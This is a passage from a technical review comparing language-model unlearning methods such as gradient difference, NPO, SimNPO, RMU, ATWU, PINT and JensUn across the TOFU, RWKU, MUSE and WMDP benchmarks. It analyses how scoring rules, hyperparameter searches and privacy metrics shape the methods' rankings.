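Gradient difference has by far the highest forgetting score and respectable utility. Its privacy score alone ruins the result:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.97} + \frac{1}{0.003} + \frac{1}{0.79}} = \frac{3}{1.03 + 333.33 + 1.27} \approx 0.009.$$

The other two scores hardly matter here, because even if both were perfect, a method with privacy score $P$ could score at most $3P/(1+2P)$ overall. At $P = 0.06$ that limit is 0.16, so NPO, AltPO and IdkDPO could not score well overall, and their order relative to each other isn't meaningful. NPO would have matched SimNPO overall with a privacy score of about 0.37.

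If gradient difference had a privacy score of 0.5 and the other two stayed the same, its overall score would be

$$\frac{3}{1.03 + 2 + 1.27} \approx 0.70.$$

It would then beat every other method and even the retrained model. A real model is unlikely to have this combination of scores, because forgetting and privacy both depend on the probabilities it gives to the forget-set answers.

A harmonic mean of 0.97 requires each of the four numbers to be at least about 0.87, so each of the four memorization metrics must be at most about 0.13. For exact memorization, the model gets at most about one token in eight right, even when given the true beginning of the answer. A truth ratio of 0.13 means that the model rates the wrong answer more than six times as likely as the right one, whereas a model without the relevant knowledge would rate the two about equally likely. Gradient difference has trained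 the model to avoid the true answers, and a membership attack easily detects such unusually low confidence.

To raise its privacy score, gradient difference would have to restore some of this probability, which would lower its forgetting score towards 0.31. At 0.31, with utility still at 0.79, its overall score would be 0.46 if privacy were 0.5, putting it third, and 0.55 if privacy were perfect, putting it first. Utility might also rise, since less ascent usually does less damage. These scores are calculated, not measured, but they give a more realistic range than 0.70 for a restrained version of gradient difference.

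Wang, Han and colleagues reached their more favourable result because they used only extraction strength, which rewards forgetting all the way down to zero, and because mixing weights undid much of the excess forgetting. Dorna and colleagues object that extraction strength cannot detect over-unlearning and that the earlier study ignored fluency on the forget set. Both objections are sound, but their own comparison has no such mixing step, so it scores gradient difference without undoing any of its over-unlearning.

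### Choosing trials without a retrained model

The excess also depends on which trial was selected for each method. Dorna and colleagues chose the one with the highest harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, then also scored that model on privacy. They left privacy out of the selection because its metrics require a retrained model and closely matched unseen text, neither of which a developer with a real deletion request would have.

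This rule favours over-unlearning. If a gradient difference trial had produced a perfect copy of the retrained model, the rule would have discarded it, because the copy would have scored 0.47 on the selection measure and the winning trial scored 0.87. Six of the eight winning models scored higher than the retrained model on this measure, and four of those six have privacy scores of 0.06 or less.

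The search was reasonably even-handed. For NPO, IdkDPO and AltPO, it covered three learning rates, three retain weights (1, 2 and 5) and three values of $\beta$ (0.05, 0.1 and 0.5). NPO therefore had the heavier retain weights that were missing from most comparisons with SimNPO. RMU and UNDIAL also had 27 configurations. Gradient difference and IdkNLL are listed with five learning rates and four retain weights up to 10, which make only 20 configurations, and the settings listed for SimNPO make 24. These differences are too small to explain a gap between 0.009 and 0.53. It matters more that none of the lists includes the number of epochs, because a method that produced a good model halfway through training could get no credit for it.

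The appendix also ranks the methods without privacy (last column of the table), which nearly reverses the order. Gradient difference rises from last to first, IdkDPO from seventh to third and NPO from sixth to fourth. RMU falls from second to fifth and SimNPO from first to sixth. Not all the newer methods fall, since AltPO rises from fourth to second, but none of them beats gradient difference.

That ranking doesn't support the simple baselines, because it gives higher scores for the behaviour that privacy tests are meant to detect. It also applies a new scoring formula to the same eight models, without choosing again among the trials. Dorna and colleagues say that model selection can significantly affect rankings. Measuring that effect would require choosing again among all the trials with privacy included. The team has published the unlearned models, so this wouldn't require new training.

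The type of average matters too. The SemEval competition, whose scoring procedure they adapted, took an ordinary average of its three parts. On an ordinary average of forgetting, privacy and utility, SimNPO would still lead with 0.65, but gradient difference would be second with 0.59, followed by AltPO with 0.55 and RMU with 0.53. The choice of average therefore affects the size of SimNPO's lead more than its first place. However, an ordinary average is too lenient here because it lets a model make up for a total failure on privacy by forgetting too much.

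Privacy scores also determine the ranking, even though the metrics behind them are fragile. Before comparing the methods, the team tested the robustness of twelve metrics by rounding an unlearned model's weights to 4 bits or briefly retraining the model on the forget set. The four membership attacks were the least robust across the two tests combined, so a good privacy score may not survive routine compression of the model. This matters more for SimNPO's 0.63 than for gradient difference's 0.003, which is so low that a modest measurement error would make little difference. In their 2025 NeurIPS slides, Dorna and colleagues still named SimNPO the best method but called the ranking "highly variable" and heavily dependent on tuning.

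### The method or the stopping point

Gradient difference probably produced models with much better privacy before reaching 0.003. The model is more confident on the forget set than on unseen text before unlearning, and less confident afterwards. If training changed the weights in small enough steps, each attack must at some point have given the same result as on the retrained model. The same argument applies to mixing the original and final weights, since each attack's result changes gradually with the proportions. However, the four attacks may not all match at the same point, and the model may have other problems even if they do.

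Dorna and colleagues say it is crucial for privacy to stop unlearning once the model behaves as it would have without training on the forget set. Neither their selection rule nor their search can identify that point, so the 0.009 reflects both gradient difference and a procedure that continues unlearning past it.

But the method is partly responsible for its poor score. Gradient difference has nothing to slow it down, so the useful stage of training can be short. With 400 forget questions and batches of 32, one pass through the forget set takes only 13 steps. A developer with no retrained model for comparison would have to guess which step was the right one. The poor score is therefore fair for judging which method is safest to use under those conditions, but not for judging which can produce the best model.

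SimNPO looks good under the same conditions. It would have scored higher under the selection rule by forgetting more, yet the selected trial ended almost exactly at the retrained model's level. This may reflect a real strength of the loss, whose weights shrink as the model forgets. The choice of search values may also have helped. SimNPO most closely resembles gradient difference when $\beta$ is near zero, but the search tried only $\beta = 3.5$ and $\beta = 4.5$, which left out the settings most likely to over-unlearn.

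NPO's results show that fading weights alone are not enough. It kept 99% of the original utility but scored 0.52 on forgetting and 0.06 on privacy. A developer who looked only at forgetting and utility would have thought the model excellent.

### Two later runs of the protocol

Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, repeated the selection and scoring on the same model. Gradient difference again scored 0.00, and NPO scored 0.02. RMU beat SimNPO this time, 0.54 to 0.49, so SimNPO's original lead of 0.01 is not evidence that it is the better method. RMU dates from March 2024 and SimNPO from later that year. Across these runs, the newer SimNPO clearly beat gradient difference and NPO with the selected settings, but it did not clearly beat RMU, an older method that is more elaborate than those two.

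Their own method is another example of the selection rule's effect. They tried seven values of the setting that controls how far the method perturbs the model at each step. The rule picked the value with the best combination of forgetting and utility, which also had the lowest privacy score of the seven, 0.74, while two others scored 1.00. This lowered the overall score only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.58, but it was still the wrong choice for anyone who cared about privacy.

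*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for the simple baselines, although all four of its researchers also worked on that study. They trained for ten epochs, averaged three runs and used the same three categories of score. The paper proposes running existing unlearning losses with existing optimizers that update each weight matrix as a whole, but it also reports results with the usual optimizer, AdamW. The table gives the AdamW results for Llama-3.2-1B with 20 authors to forget.

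| Model or method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Retrained model | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Gradient difference | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the scales differ. The original model gets 0.38 for privacy here and 0.10 in the 2025 comparison. Comparing each method with the original and retrained models avoids most of this problem. In 2025, gradient difference had worse privacy than the original model, which had unlearned nothing, and it forgot far more than the retrained model. Here its privacy score is about two thirds of the way from the original model's to the retrained model's, and it forgets slightly less than the retrained model, so the method does not inherently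 produce a near-zero score.

NPO gains even more from the new runs. It nearly matches the retrained model on forgetting and utility, ties with RMU overall, and scores within 0.03 of perfect unlearning on this scale. This supports the claim that a simple baseline can perform as well as a more elaborate method from the same period. The table doesn't include SimNPO, so this result isn't evidence against it.

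Gradient difference still trails both rivals by 0.12, mainly because it loses about a quarter of the original utility. Its results are also less consistent. With 10 authors to forget, it scored 0.55 and NPO 0.54. On the 3-billion-parameter model with 20 authors, it scored 0.38 and NPO 0.72. In that case it unlearned too little rather than too much. Its privacy score of 0.43 was barely above the original model's 0.39, and the model retained most of the forget set.

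Choi and colleagues trace much of this to the learning rate. When they used gradient difference to make the larger model forget 10 authors, the model forgot almost nothing at low rates and lost knowledge it was meant to keep at high ones. With SOAP, an existing optimizer that updates whole weight matrices, privacy scores were best at intermediate rates. The best rate changes with the size of the forget set, the size of the model and the loss, so a setting that works for one deletion request may fail on the next.

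## New methods of 2026 against rivals tuned by their authors

If the best settings change with the model, the loss and the size of the forget set, a fair comparison requires searching for them again on every test. Some researchers who proposed new methods in 2026 did this for the older methods as well as their own. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) went furthest in *Learning What to Forget*, tuning each method by Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. Their method came first on both of their main tests, but one older method did far better than its reputation suggested.

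### Learning which words to forget

Most words in a forget-set answer carry nothing that the model has to forget. In the TOFU answer about Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction, the fact is in the last two words, and making "writes in the genre of" less likely only damages the model's English. The method that Yüce and colleagues propose, ATWU (alternating token-weighted unlearning), learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every token while it unlearns:

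$$z_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h_t}}.$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's internal representation at token $t$, and $w$ is a single learned vector that all tokens share. It starts at zero, so every token begins with a weight of 1/2. If $p_t$ is the token's probability and $R(\theta)$ the ordinary training loss on the retain set, ATWU minimizes

$$\alpha\, R(\theta) + \gamma \sum_t z_t\, p_t^{\,\beta z_t} \log p_t.$$

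Two further terms push each weight towards 0 or 1 and hold the average weight near a chosen level. Training alternates between five updates of the model and one of $w$.

Nobody has to label the tokens. In theory, a token should get a high weight if the model can forget it and still do as well as possible on the retain set. In practice, this signal emerges only as unlearning proceeds. Yüce and colleagues found that $w$ identified the facts when trained on a retrained model, but not when trained on the original model, which predicts every memorized token almost perfectly.

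The factor $p_t^{\,\beta z_t}$ is a version of WGA's weight. Yüce and colleagues point out that this factor gives the loss a minimum, at $p_t = e^{-1/\beta}$ for a token of full weight. With $\beta = 7$, which they used on TOFU, the minimum is at a probability of 0.87, and a model that stopped there would still reproduce most of the answers. Their unlearned model reproduces hardly any, so the code probably treats the factor as a constant, as WGA does, which removes the minimum.

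### The two-stage search

On TOFU, the first stage used Llama-3.2-1B with 20 authors to forget and gave each method 50 trials of ten epochs. The first trial used the settings that the method's original paper recommends. The program then varied the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, the forget and retain weights from 0.1 to 5 each, and any settings specific to the method. For NPO, this was $\beta$, from 0.05 to 0.2, and for RMU, the steering coefficient, from 0.5 to 10, and the layer, from 4 to 12. Gradient difference has none, so the program could choose between two retain losses instead. The second stage moved to Llama-3.1-8B, kept the other settings, and tried five learning rates within a factor of five of the first stage's.

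On RWKU, the forget set consists of paragraphs about ten real people, and the test consists of questions about them. The benchmark has no retain set, so Yüce and colleagues used texts about ten other people instead. They ran each method on Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters), with 20 one-epoch trials at a fixed learning rate, then five trials with different learning rates over the full five epochs.

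In both stages, the program maximized a substitute for the score that the study reports. The reported score requires a language model to judge the answers, and one full evaluation costs about $180. On TOFU, the substitute was extraction strength (ES) on the retain set minus ES on the forget set. On RWKU, it was a similar difference in word overlap.

Some of the selected settings are far from those in earlier papers. On TOFU, NPO's retain weight is 34 times its forget weight, not far below the allowed maximum of 50. When Fan and colleagues compared NPO with SimNPO, they went no higher than 1.5.

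### Results on invented authors and real people

For each forget-set question, GPT-5.4-mini grades the model's answers to several paraphrases. It does so both with and without a few retain-set questions and answers in the prompt, and only the most revealing answer counts. Let $J_f$ be the average of these worst cases on the forget set, $J_r$ the average grade on the retain set, and $J_f^0$ and $J_r^0$ the original model's values. Then

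$$\text{forgetting} = 1-\frac{J_f}{J_f^0}, \qquad \text{damage} = 1-\frac{J_r}{J_r^0},$$

and unlearning quality is forgetting minus damage, or zero if that is negative. On a sample of 440 answers, the judge agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time. The table gives all three as percentages, for the largest TOFU task on Llama-3.1-8B and for RWKU. DPO trains the model to prefer an alternative answer to the original one.

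| Method | TOFU, forgetting | TOFU, damage | TOFU, quality | RWKU, forgetting | RWKU, damage | RWKU, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 39.7 | 17.3 | 22.4 | 81.9 | 36.7 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 59.5 | 15.0 | 44.5 | 12.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 | 8.5 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 51.8 | 29.7 | 22.1 |
| WGA | 66.8 | 4.8 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 26.1 | 51.9 |
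| SatImp | 78.6 | 3.0 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 29.3 | 48.0 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | not run | not run | not run |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 36.1 | 49.3 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 81.4 | 22.7 | 58.7 |

RMU beats four newer methods on TOFU (NPO, SimNPO, WGA and SatImp), which supports the claim about older methods. Yüce and colleagues attribute the improvement to settings that other studies had not tuned. Wang, Han and colleagues, for instance, had varied RMU's layer and coefficient but not its learning rate. In Yüce and colleagues' experiments, RMU needed a learning rate of $2.2\times10^{-4}$, seven to fifteen times the other methods' rates on the larger model. Their search also chose layer 4, the lowest in its range, so an earlier layer might do better.

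RMU beat ATWU on the measure that the search optimized, with an ES difference of 0.956 against 0.940. ATWU's 5.8-point lead appears only in the judge's grades and comes from a single run of each method. RMU ran on only one of the six TOFU tasks.

JensUn is the closest rival on TOFU, but the model it produces there is hardly usable. The method, from *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model towards a refusal on the forget set and towards the original model's probabilities on the retain set. Both objectives use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and never exceeds $\log 2$. After unlearning on TOFU, the model's score for varied, non-repetitive text fell from 546 to 236. On general instructions, a judge comparing its answers with the original model's gave it a win rate of 11%, where 50% means equal quality. On RWKU, the JensUn model wrote normally,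 with a text score of 523 against 529 before unlearning and a win rate of 46.5%. The damage on TOFU may therefore come partly from the search, which used only ES and could not detect bad writing on other topics.

These scores, like the selection rule Dorna and colleagues used, reward forgetting beyond the retrained model's level. The study also has no membership test, so it doesn't show whether the winning methods over-unlearned.

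### Smaller tasks and larger models

ATWU's lead is less consistent on the other TOFU tasks, for which Yüce and colleagues reused the settings from the search with 20 authors. The table gives unlearning quality.

| Method | 1B, 2 authors | 1B, 10 authors | 1B, 20 authors | 8B, 2 authors | 8B, 10 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.3 | 8.4 | 24.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| DPO | 72.2 | 34.2 | 31.6 | 70.6 | 43.3 |
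| NPO | 40.7 | 36.9 | 54.6 | 45.7 | 37.8 |
| SimNPO | 33.7 | 30.1 | 33.9 | 47.9 | 38.4 |
| ATWU | 29.5 | 45.0 | 78.1 | 50.0 | 78.2 |

With only 2 authors to forget, DPO, a baseline in the original TOFU paper, wins easily on both models. Yüce and colleagues suggest that ATWU has too little data on these tasks to learn its token weights. With only 40 forget questions, each one changes the forgetting score by about 2.5 points, but DPO's lead is much larger than that. DPO's general answers also got worse on the larger model, with a win rate of 36%, but not on the smaller one.

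NPO beats SimNPO on all three tasks with the smaller model but loses to it on all three with the larger one, counting the main TOFU result. Neither looks like a reliable improvement on the other. Gradient difference scores below 25 throughout, despite 50 trials to tune at most four settings. Its low ES on the forget set in the main task (0.096) suggested successful forgetting, but the judge still found 60% of the facts when it used the worst paraphrase.

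### Where gradient difference beats NPO

On RWKU, gradient difference scored 45.2, SimNPO 22.1 and NPO 8.5. Gradient difference and NPO damaged retained knowledge about equally (37% and 39%), but gradient difference scored 82 on forgetting and NPO only 48. These two methods are therefore compared at nearly equal retention, unlike those in many other comparisons.

This may be because NPO slows unlearning early on long texts, and the forget set consists of whole paragraphs. SimNPO, which corrects for length, did better than NPO but still worse than gradient difference.

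The search ranges may also have affected the results. After preliminary runs, Yüce and colleagues searched learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ for NPO and SimNPO but from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ for gradient difference, so neither NPO nor SimNPO ran at the low rates that suited gradient difference. But gradient difference might have improved further at even lower rates, because its best rate was near the bottom of its range and its search score was still rising as the rate fell.

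This is good evidence that a simple baseline, gradient difference, can beat the newer SimNPO on real knowledge from pretraining. But the latest losses score higher than gradient difference, WGA, SatImp and JensUn by 3 to 7 points and ATWU by 13.5. Yüce and colleagues also added ATWU's learned weights to NPO and SimNPO, which raised their scores to 18.9 and 37.8, both still below ordinary gradient difference.

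### A better loss or better labels

Earlier comparisons did not show whether a fading weight such as WGA's has any benefit that a better retain weight and learning rate could not provide. Yüce and colleagues tuned both for gradient difference, and WGA still led by 40 points on the main TOFU task and by 7 on RWKU. But they fixed the number of epochs, so early stopping could still account for some of the difference.

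They also tested how much it helps to know which tokens carry the facts. They took token labels that another team had published for TOFU and combined them with plain ascent and with the saturated loss, their name for a loss that fades as WGA's does. The table gives unlearning quality on the 1-billion-parameter model with 20 authors to forget. In the first row, the two methods are ordinary gradient difference and WGA.

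| Token weights | Plain ascent | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 41.5 |
| Learned by ATWU | 27.2 | 58.5 |
| Published labels | 39.5 | 86.2 |

WGA scores two points higher than plain ascent with the published labels. In single runs that amounts to a tie, but even a tie is surprising because WGA has no information about the tokens. The labels alone add 15 points to gradient difference and the saturated loss alone adds 17, while the two together add 61. Plain ascent evidently keeps raising the loss on the right tokens for so long that most of the benefit of the labels is lost.

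The complete ATWU, which also puts the learned weight into the exponent, reaches 78.1, close to the result with the labels. For a real deletion request, those labels would be expensive to produce, and somebody would have to read the private data to make them.

WGA's success doesn't come from identifying the tokens that carry facts. When Yüce and colleagues ranked the tokens within each answer by WGA's weights, a token that carried a fact outranked an ordinary one only 33% of the time, which is worse than chance. With ATWU's weights, the figure was 75%. This fits the view that WGA helps mainly by limiting how far the ascent goes.

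### Whole frontiers instead of single winners

When a search picks one winning setting, the result depends on the rule for choosing it. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) avoided this by comparing all the trade-offs that each method could reach. They used roughly 2,000 GPU-hours to run about 2,400 settings across eight tests, covering their own method and six older ones: gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU.

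Their method, PINT, works on the representation $z$ from which the model predicts the next token $x$. A model can recite a memorized text only if $z$ carries information about $x$. PINT therefore makes the two statistically independent on the forget set. It measures their dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For a batch of $m$ positions, this is

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_v \Big\lVert \sum_{j:\,x_j=v} \big(\phi(z_j)-\mu\big) \Big\rVert^2.$$

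The function $\phi$ maps each representation into a space where nearby points stand for similar representations, and $\mu$ is the average over the batch. For every token $v$, the formula compares the representations that come before $v$ with the average. If those before "florist" do not differ from the rest, the model has no basis for predicting "florist". A second term keeps representations on the retain set close to the original model's.

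Shkabrii and colleagues prove a link between this quantity and recitation. Let EM be the share of forget-set tokens that the model predicts correctly, and $\text{EM}_\perp$ the share it would get right if somebody shuffled the true tokens. The second is only about 0.01 on TOFU. Then

$$\text{EM} - \text{EM}_\perp \le C_\theta\sqrt{\text{HSIC}}.$$

However, $C_\theta$ depends on the model and can grow while HSIC shrinks. But in the models they measured, the right-hand side always stayed below its starting value.

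To compare the methods, they took the highest utility that any run of a method kept while forgetting at least a fraction $f$ of the way to the target. Call this $U(f)$, as a share of the original utility. The summary score is the area

$$A = \int_0^1 U(f)\,df,$$

which is 1 for a method that reaches the target at no cost. The target is the retrained model's score on TOFU and MUSE, random guessing on WMDP, and no detectable trace in a test with poisoned data. Forgetting beyond the target earns nothing extra, so over-unlearning can't raise the area.

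PINT averaged 0.95, and no older method averaged more than 0.90. On six of the eight tests, PINT came first or within 1% of the best. Its largest lead was on the poisoned data, where 48 of the model's pretraining sequences had random noise added to them. The test checks whether the model's gradients still line up with that noise. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the original utility, and the best older method kept 63%. The average counts the three TOFU tasks as one, so the poison test makes up a sixth of it and could account for much of the 0.05 lead.

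PINT's lead also depends on what counts as forgetting. On MUSE News, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the articles as badly as the retrained model. When the test was only whether the model had stopped reciting the text, PINT matched the retrained model while keeping 91% of the original utility. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, came within 8 points of that at 83%, and RMU kept 68%.

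NPO and UNDIAL had higher utility on TOFU than the original model. They train on retain-set answers, some of which are also in the utility test. Shkabrii and colleagues capped utility at 100% when they computed the areas. The cap is reasonable, but it removes an advantage these older methods have on the usual measure.

Comparing frontiers is fair only if the methods get similar numbers of runs over equally suitable ranges, because another run can raise a frontier but never lower it. On the poisoned data, each method had nine runs. On MUSE and WMDP, gradient difference had only its learning rate tuned and its retain weight stayed fixed, while SimNPO had four or five settings tuned. Poor results for gradient difference on those tests would be weak evidence of how it would do with a better retain weight. The six rivals also don't include WGA, JensUn or ATWU, so PINT's lead is over an older generation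 of methods.

Shkabrii and colleagues did give RMU extra tuning in a test that they designed themselves. Each of 1,024 invented people has an occupation and a university major, and the model must forget the occupations of 256 of them but keep the majors. RMU pushes all forget-set representations to one point, which also makes them independent of the next token but removes more information than necessary. It lowered accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%. Tuning RMU's layer and other settings didn't close the gap. RMU's good score on TOFU therefore doesn't mean that it can separate two facts about the same person.

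### Questions that ask for the topic

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* shows another weakness of RMU. Its test covers four real topics with 25 facts each, and the model must not reveal any of these facts, however the question is worded. Direct questions name the topic and ask for the fact. Reverse questions give the fact and ask for the topic, as in "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" Indirect questions leave out the topic's name and require an extra step of reasoning.

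The team tuned ten methods on one topic, the Challenger disaster, with Llama-3.2-3B, varying first the learning rate and then the weight of one of the two losses. After RMU, the model revealed 8% of the facts when asked direct questions but 96% when asked reverse ones. In a related run with simpler training data, RMU reacted to every capitalized "Challenger" but not to the word in lower case. The forgetting seems to be tied to the name, which reverse questions don't contain.

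However, the team left the remaining settings at the values from OpenUnlearning. For RMU, these presumably included the layer and the steering coefficient, which Yüce and colleagues consider important. The TOFU test by Yüce and colleagues used paraphrases but no reverse questions. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and neither shows how a fully tuned RMU would perform on reverse questions.

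The team then gave the five best methods a harder test, making the model forget all four topics one after another. These methods included PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem, and the team's new method, JensUn++. JensUn++ trains the model to give a natural refusal, even after it has begun the old answer. It also rescales the forget loss during training so that neither loss dominates. All figures in the table are percentages, and gibberish is measured in answers on the forgotten topics.

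| Method | Llama, facts revealed | Llama, retained questions | Llama, gibberish | Ministral, facts revealed | Ministral, retained questions | Ministral, gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95 | 53.2 | 0.4 | 88 | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Gradient difference | 38 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 6 | 39.9 | 94.1 |
| NPO | 29 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 36 | 41.4 | 12.8 |
| PDU | 33 | 51.8 | 79.6 | 15 | 42.2 | 58.0 |
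| JensUn | 14 | 50.0 | 77.2 | 4 | 47.9 | 73.2 |
| JensUn++ | 3 | 51.6 | 0.0 | 3 | 50.1 | 0.0 |

JensUn is the best older rival. JensUn++, the new version, beats it by 11 facts out of 100 on Llama and by one on Ministral, and retains about 2 points more on each model. The bigger difference is in answer quality, since JensUn++ never produced gibberish and JensUn did about three quarters of the time. A refusal is much better for the user than gibberish, although it can reveal that a deletion was requested, as a guardrail's refusals can.

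Gradient difference is again competitive with NPO on real knowledge. Ministral revealed 6 facts after gradient difference and 36 after NPO, though retention was 1.5 points lower with gradient difference. On the Challenger topic alone, gradient difference was better on both measures, with 4% of facts revealed against 12% for NPO, and 45.2% of other questions answered correctly against 39.8%. In the four-topic test on Llama, NPO forgot more but gradient difference retained more. NPO's clear advantage over gradient difference on TOFU may therefore not extend to knowledge learned in pretraining.

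### When the search removes the forget term

A search can also produce a method that barely counts as unlearning. In *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), the search over gradient difference's settings set the forget weight to zero on one split, leaving only ordinary training on the retain set.

Such a result is possible because a model can forget some of what it memorized when further training leaves that material out. A score that combines forgetting with utility can be highest without the ascent term if that term would reduce utility more than it improved forgetting. On TOFU, retain-set training may also raise utility, as it did for NPO in the runs by Shkabrii and colleagues.

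Retain-only training is a useful control, because any method that can't beat it gains nothing from its forget loss. Yüce and colleagues could not have found it in their search, since their forget weights started at 0.1. Readers also can't recognize it in a results table that lists only "gradient difference" and a score, so the selected settings have to appear next to the scores, as they do in Yüce and colleagues' paper.

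### The organizer as contestant

In all these studies, the people who proposed the new method also chose the tests, the ranges and the score. Equal numbers of trials don't remove this advantage, because researchers spend months developing their own method before the search begins. Yüce and colleagues ran some of their side experiments on an earlier version of their code, in which ATWU scored 66.6 on a task where the final version scores 78.1. No rival had a comparable round of improvements. ATWU also has settings outside the search, such as how often to update $w$. In the earlier version, updating it at every step instead of every fifth lowered the score to 31.1.

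They took several steps to limit the advantage. Every search on TOFU started from the rival's own recommended settings. A fixed rule picked the winning trial, except for SatImp on RWKU, where they rejected the top trial because it had forgotten too little. They also published the tasks on which ATWU lost. Shkabrii and colleagues didn't pick a winning trial at all, and they released their code. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* found that pairing forget and retain questions of the same form helped every method, so it gave this feature of JensUn++ to the rivals too. It also tested the methods on three topics that hadn't been used for tuning. But the same team built the training data, the test, the winning method and, in earlier work, the strongest rival.

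The ranking among the rivals deserves more trust than the new method's lead over them. Yüce and colleagues had nothing to gain from making RMU a strong competitor, or from showing that gradient difference beats NPO and SimNPO on RWKU. They could still have given one rival a better tuning range than another, as the learning rates on RWKU show, but they had no obvious reason to favor either. Similarly trustworthy evidence for ATWU, PINT and JensUn++ would be a good result in a comparison that someone else runs.

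## Twelve methods compared on hazardous knowledge

Much of the evidence on RMU and gradient difference comes from TOFU, which uses facts about invented authors. A model learns hazardous biology from many pretraining documents that also teach it ordinary science, so the TOFU rankings may not carry over. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, first released in October 2025, tested twelve methods on the biology part of WMDP. The team avoided TOFU and MUSE partly because the fine-tuning that plants the facts made the models worse at following instructions before unlearning began, which makes it harder to measure the damage from unlearning.

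### Three families of methods

The study groups the methods by what they train the model to do on the forget set. Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions away from those of the original model. This group includes gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and two versions of NPO designed to make the knowledge harder to recover. One, NPO+SAM, trains the model toward weights where small changes do little to undo the forgetting. The other, NPO+IRM, adds a penalty meant to keep the forgetting stable when somebody later fine-tunes the model for another task.

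Representation-based methods change the model's internal activations. RMU is the oldest. Representation rerouting (RR) makes the activations on forget text point in a different direction from the original model's and does not use a random target. RMU+LAT and TAR extend RMU with training against simulated attacks.

Rejection-based methods teach the model to refuse. DPO trains it to prefer a refusal to the old answer. IDK+AP trains it directly on refusals and adds a term that favours normal answers on the retain set. ELM trains the model to write as the original model would if a prompt described it as a novice in the subject.

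The base model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The forget set was plain biosecurity text. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, with nothing included specifically to preserve the model's knowledge of safe biology. For DPO, IDK+AP and the divergence-driven methods, the team searched learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ and retain weights from 1 to 5. It also searched $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 for NPO, SimNPO, DPO and IDK+AP. For the other five methods, including RMU, it used settings from an earlier benchmark.

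These ranges may have hurt NPO, whose retain weight could not go above 5, far below the value that Yüce and colleagues' search chose on TOFU. The range for $\beta$ also keeps SimNPO's weight on a passage from fading much as the passage becomes less likely. If a passage's average token probability falls to 0.01, the factor $2\bar p^{\,\beta}/(1+\bar p^{\,\beta})$ is still 0.77 at $\beta = 0.1$, but would be 0.00002 at $\beta = 2.5$. SimNPO was therefore close to gradient difference here, with each passage's weight divided by its length.

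### Whether later methods beat the earliest

The team scored forgetting and retained ability, each by averaging results from a multiple-choice test and a written one. Representation-based methods generally balanced the two best, followed by rejection-based and then divergence-driven methods. The table shows where later methods improved on the earliest one in each family.

| Family | Earliest method tested | Best balance of forgetting and retention | Later methods that resist recovery better |
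|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence-driven | Gradient difference | SimNPO | NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM |
| Representation-based | RMU | RMU | TAR |
| Rejection-based | DPO | DPO | None consistently |

The divergence-driven family is the only one in which a later method has a better balance than the earliest, and SimNPO's loss was nearly the same as gradient difference's at these settings. TAR had better resistance than RMU but did much worse on written tests of retained ability. IDK+AP retained much less than DPO, although running a few epochs of DPO first reduced the loss of ability. RMU's first place is consistent with its strong result on TOFU after tuning. Both results support the claim about older methods, but neither supports gradient difference.

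How well the methods kept hazardous knowledge suppressed depended on what was done to the model after unlearning. Among the methods without special protection, the divergence-driven ones generally let less of that knowledge return than RMU and RR did when the model was retrained on forget-set text or given adversarial prompts. Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks could reverse this order, with RMU more resistant than NPO on multiple-choice questions. NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM and TAR improved resistance to both retraining on forget-set text and fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, while RMU+LAT did not consistently improve on RMU. Among the rejection-based methods, IDK+AP resisted adversarial prompts almost completely and ELM hardly at all.

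The team suspects that divergence-driven methods resist adversarial prompts partly because the models can no longer write well enough to reveal anything. This damage might also explain some of the models' resistance to retraining. In discussing compression, the team warns against mistaking damage for resistance and insists on reporting retained ability alongside resistance.

The effects of compression also suggest that results on planted knowledge may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. When the team rounded the weights to 4 bits, NPO's score on questions about the forgotten books in MUSE rose from 2 to 30, but its accuracy on WMDP stayed at 28%. RMU's WMDP accuracy went from 27% to 26%. NPO's MMLU score stayed at 46%, while RMU's fell from 60% to 56%, still ten points higher than NPO's.

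Members of this team developed SimNPO, NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM, so they had no obvious reason to rank the divergence-driven family last. This makes the ranking more believable. But their finding that the added protections work deserves an independent check.

### Choosing a letter and writing an answer

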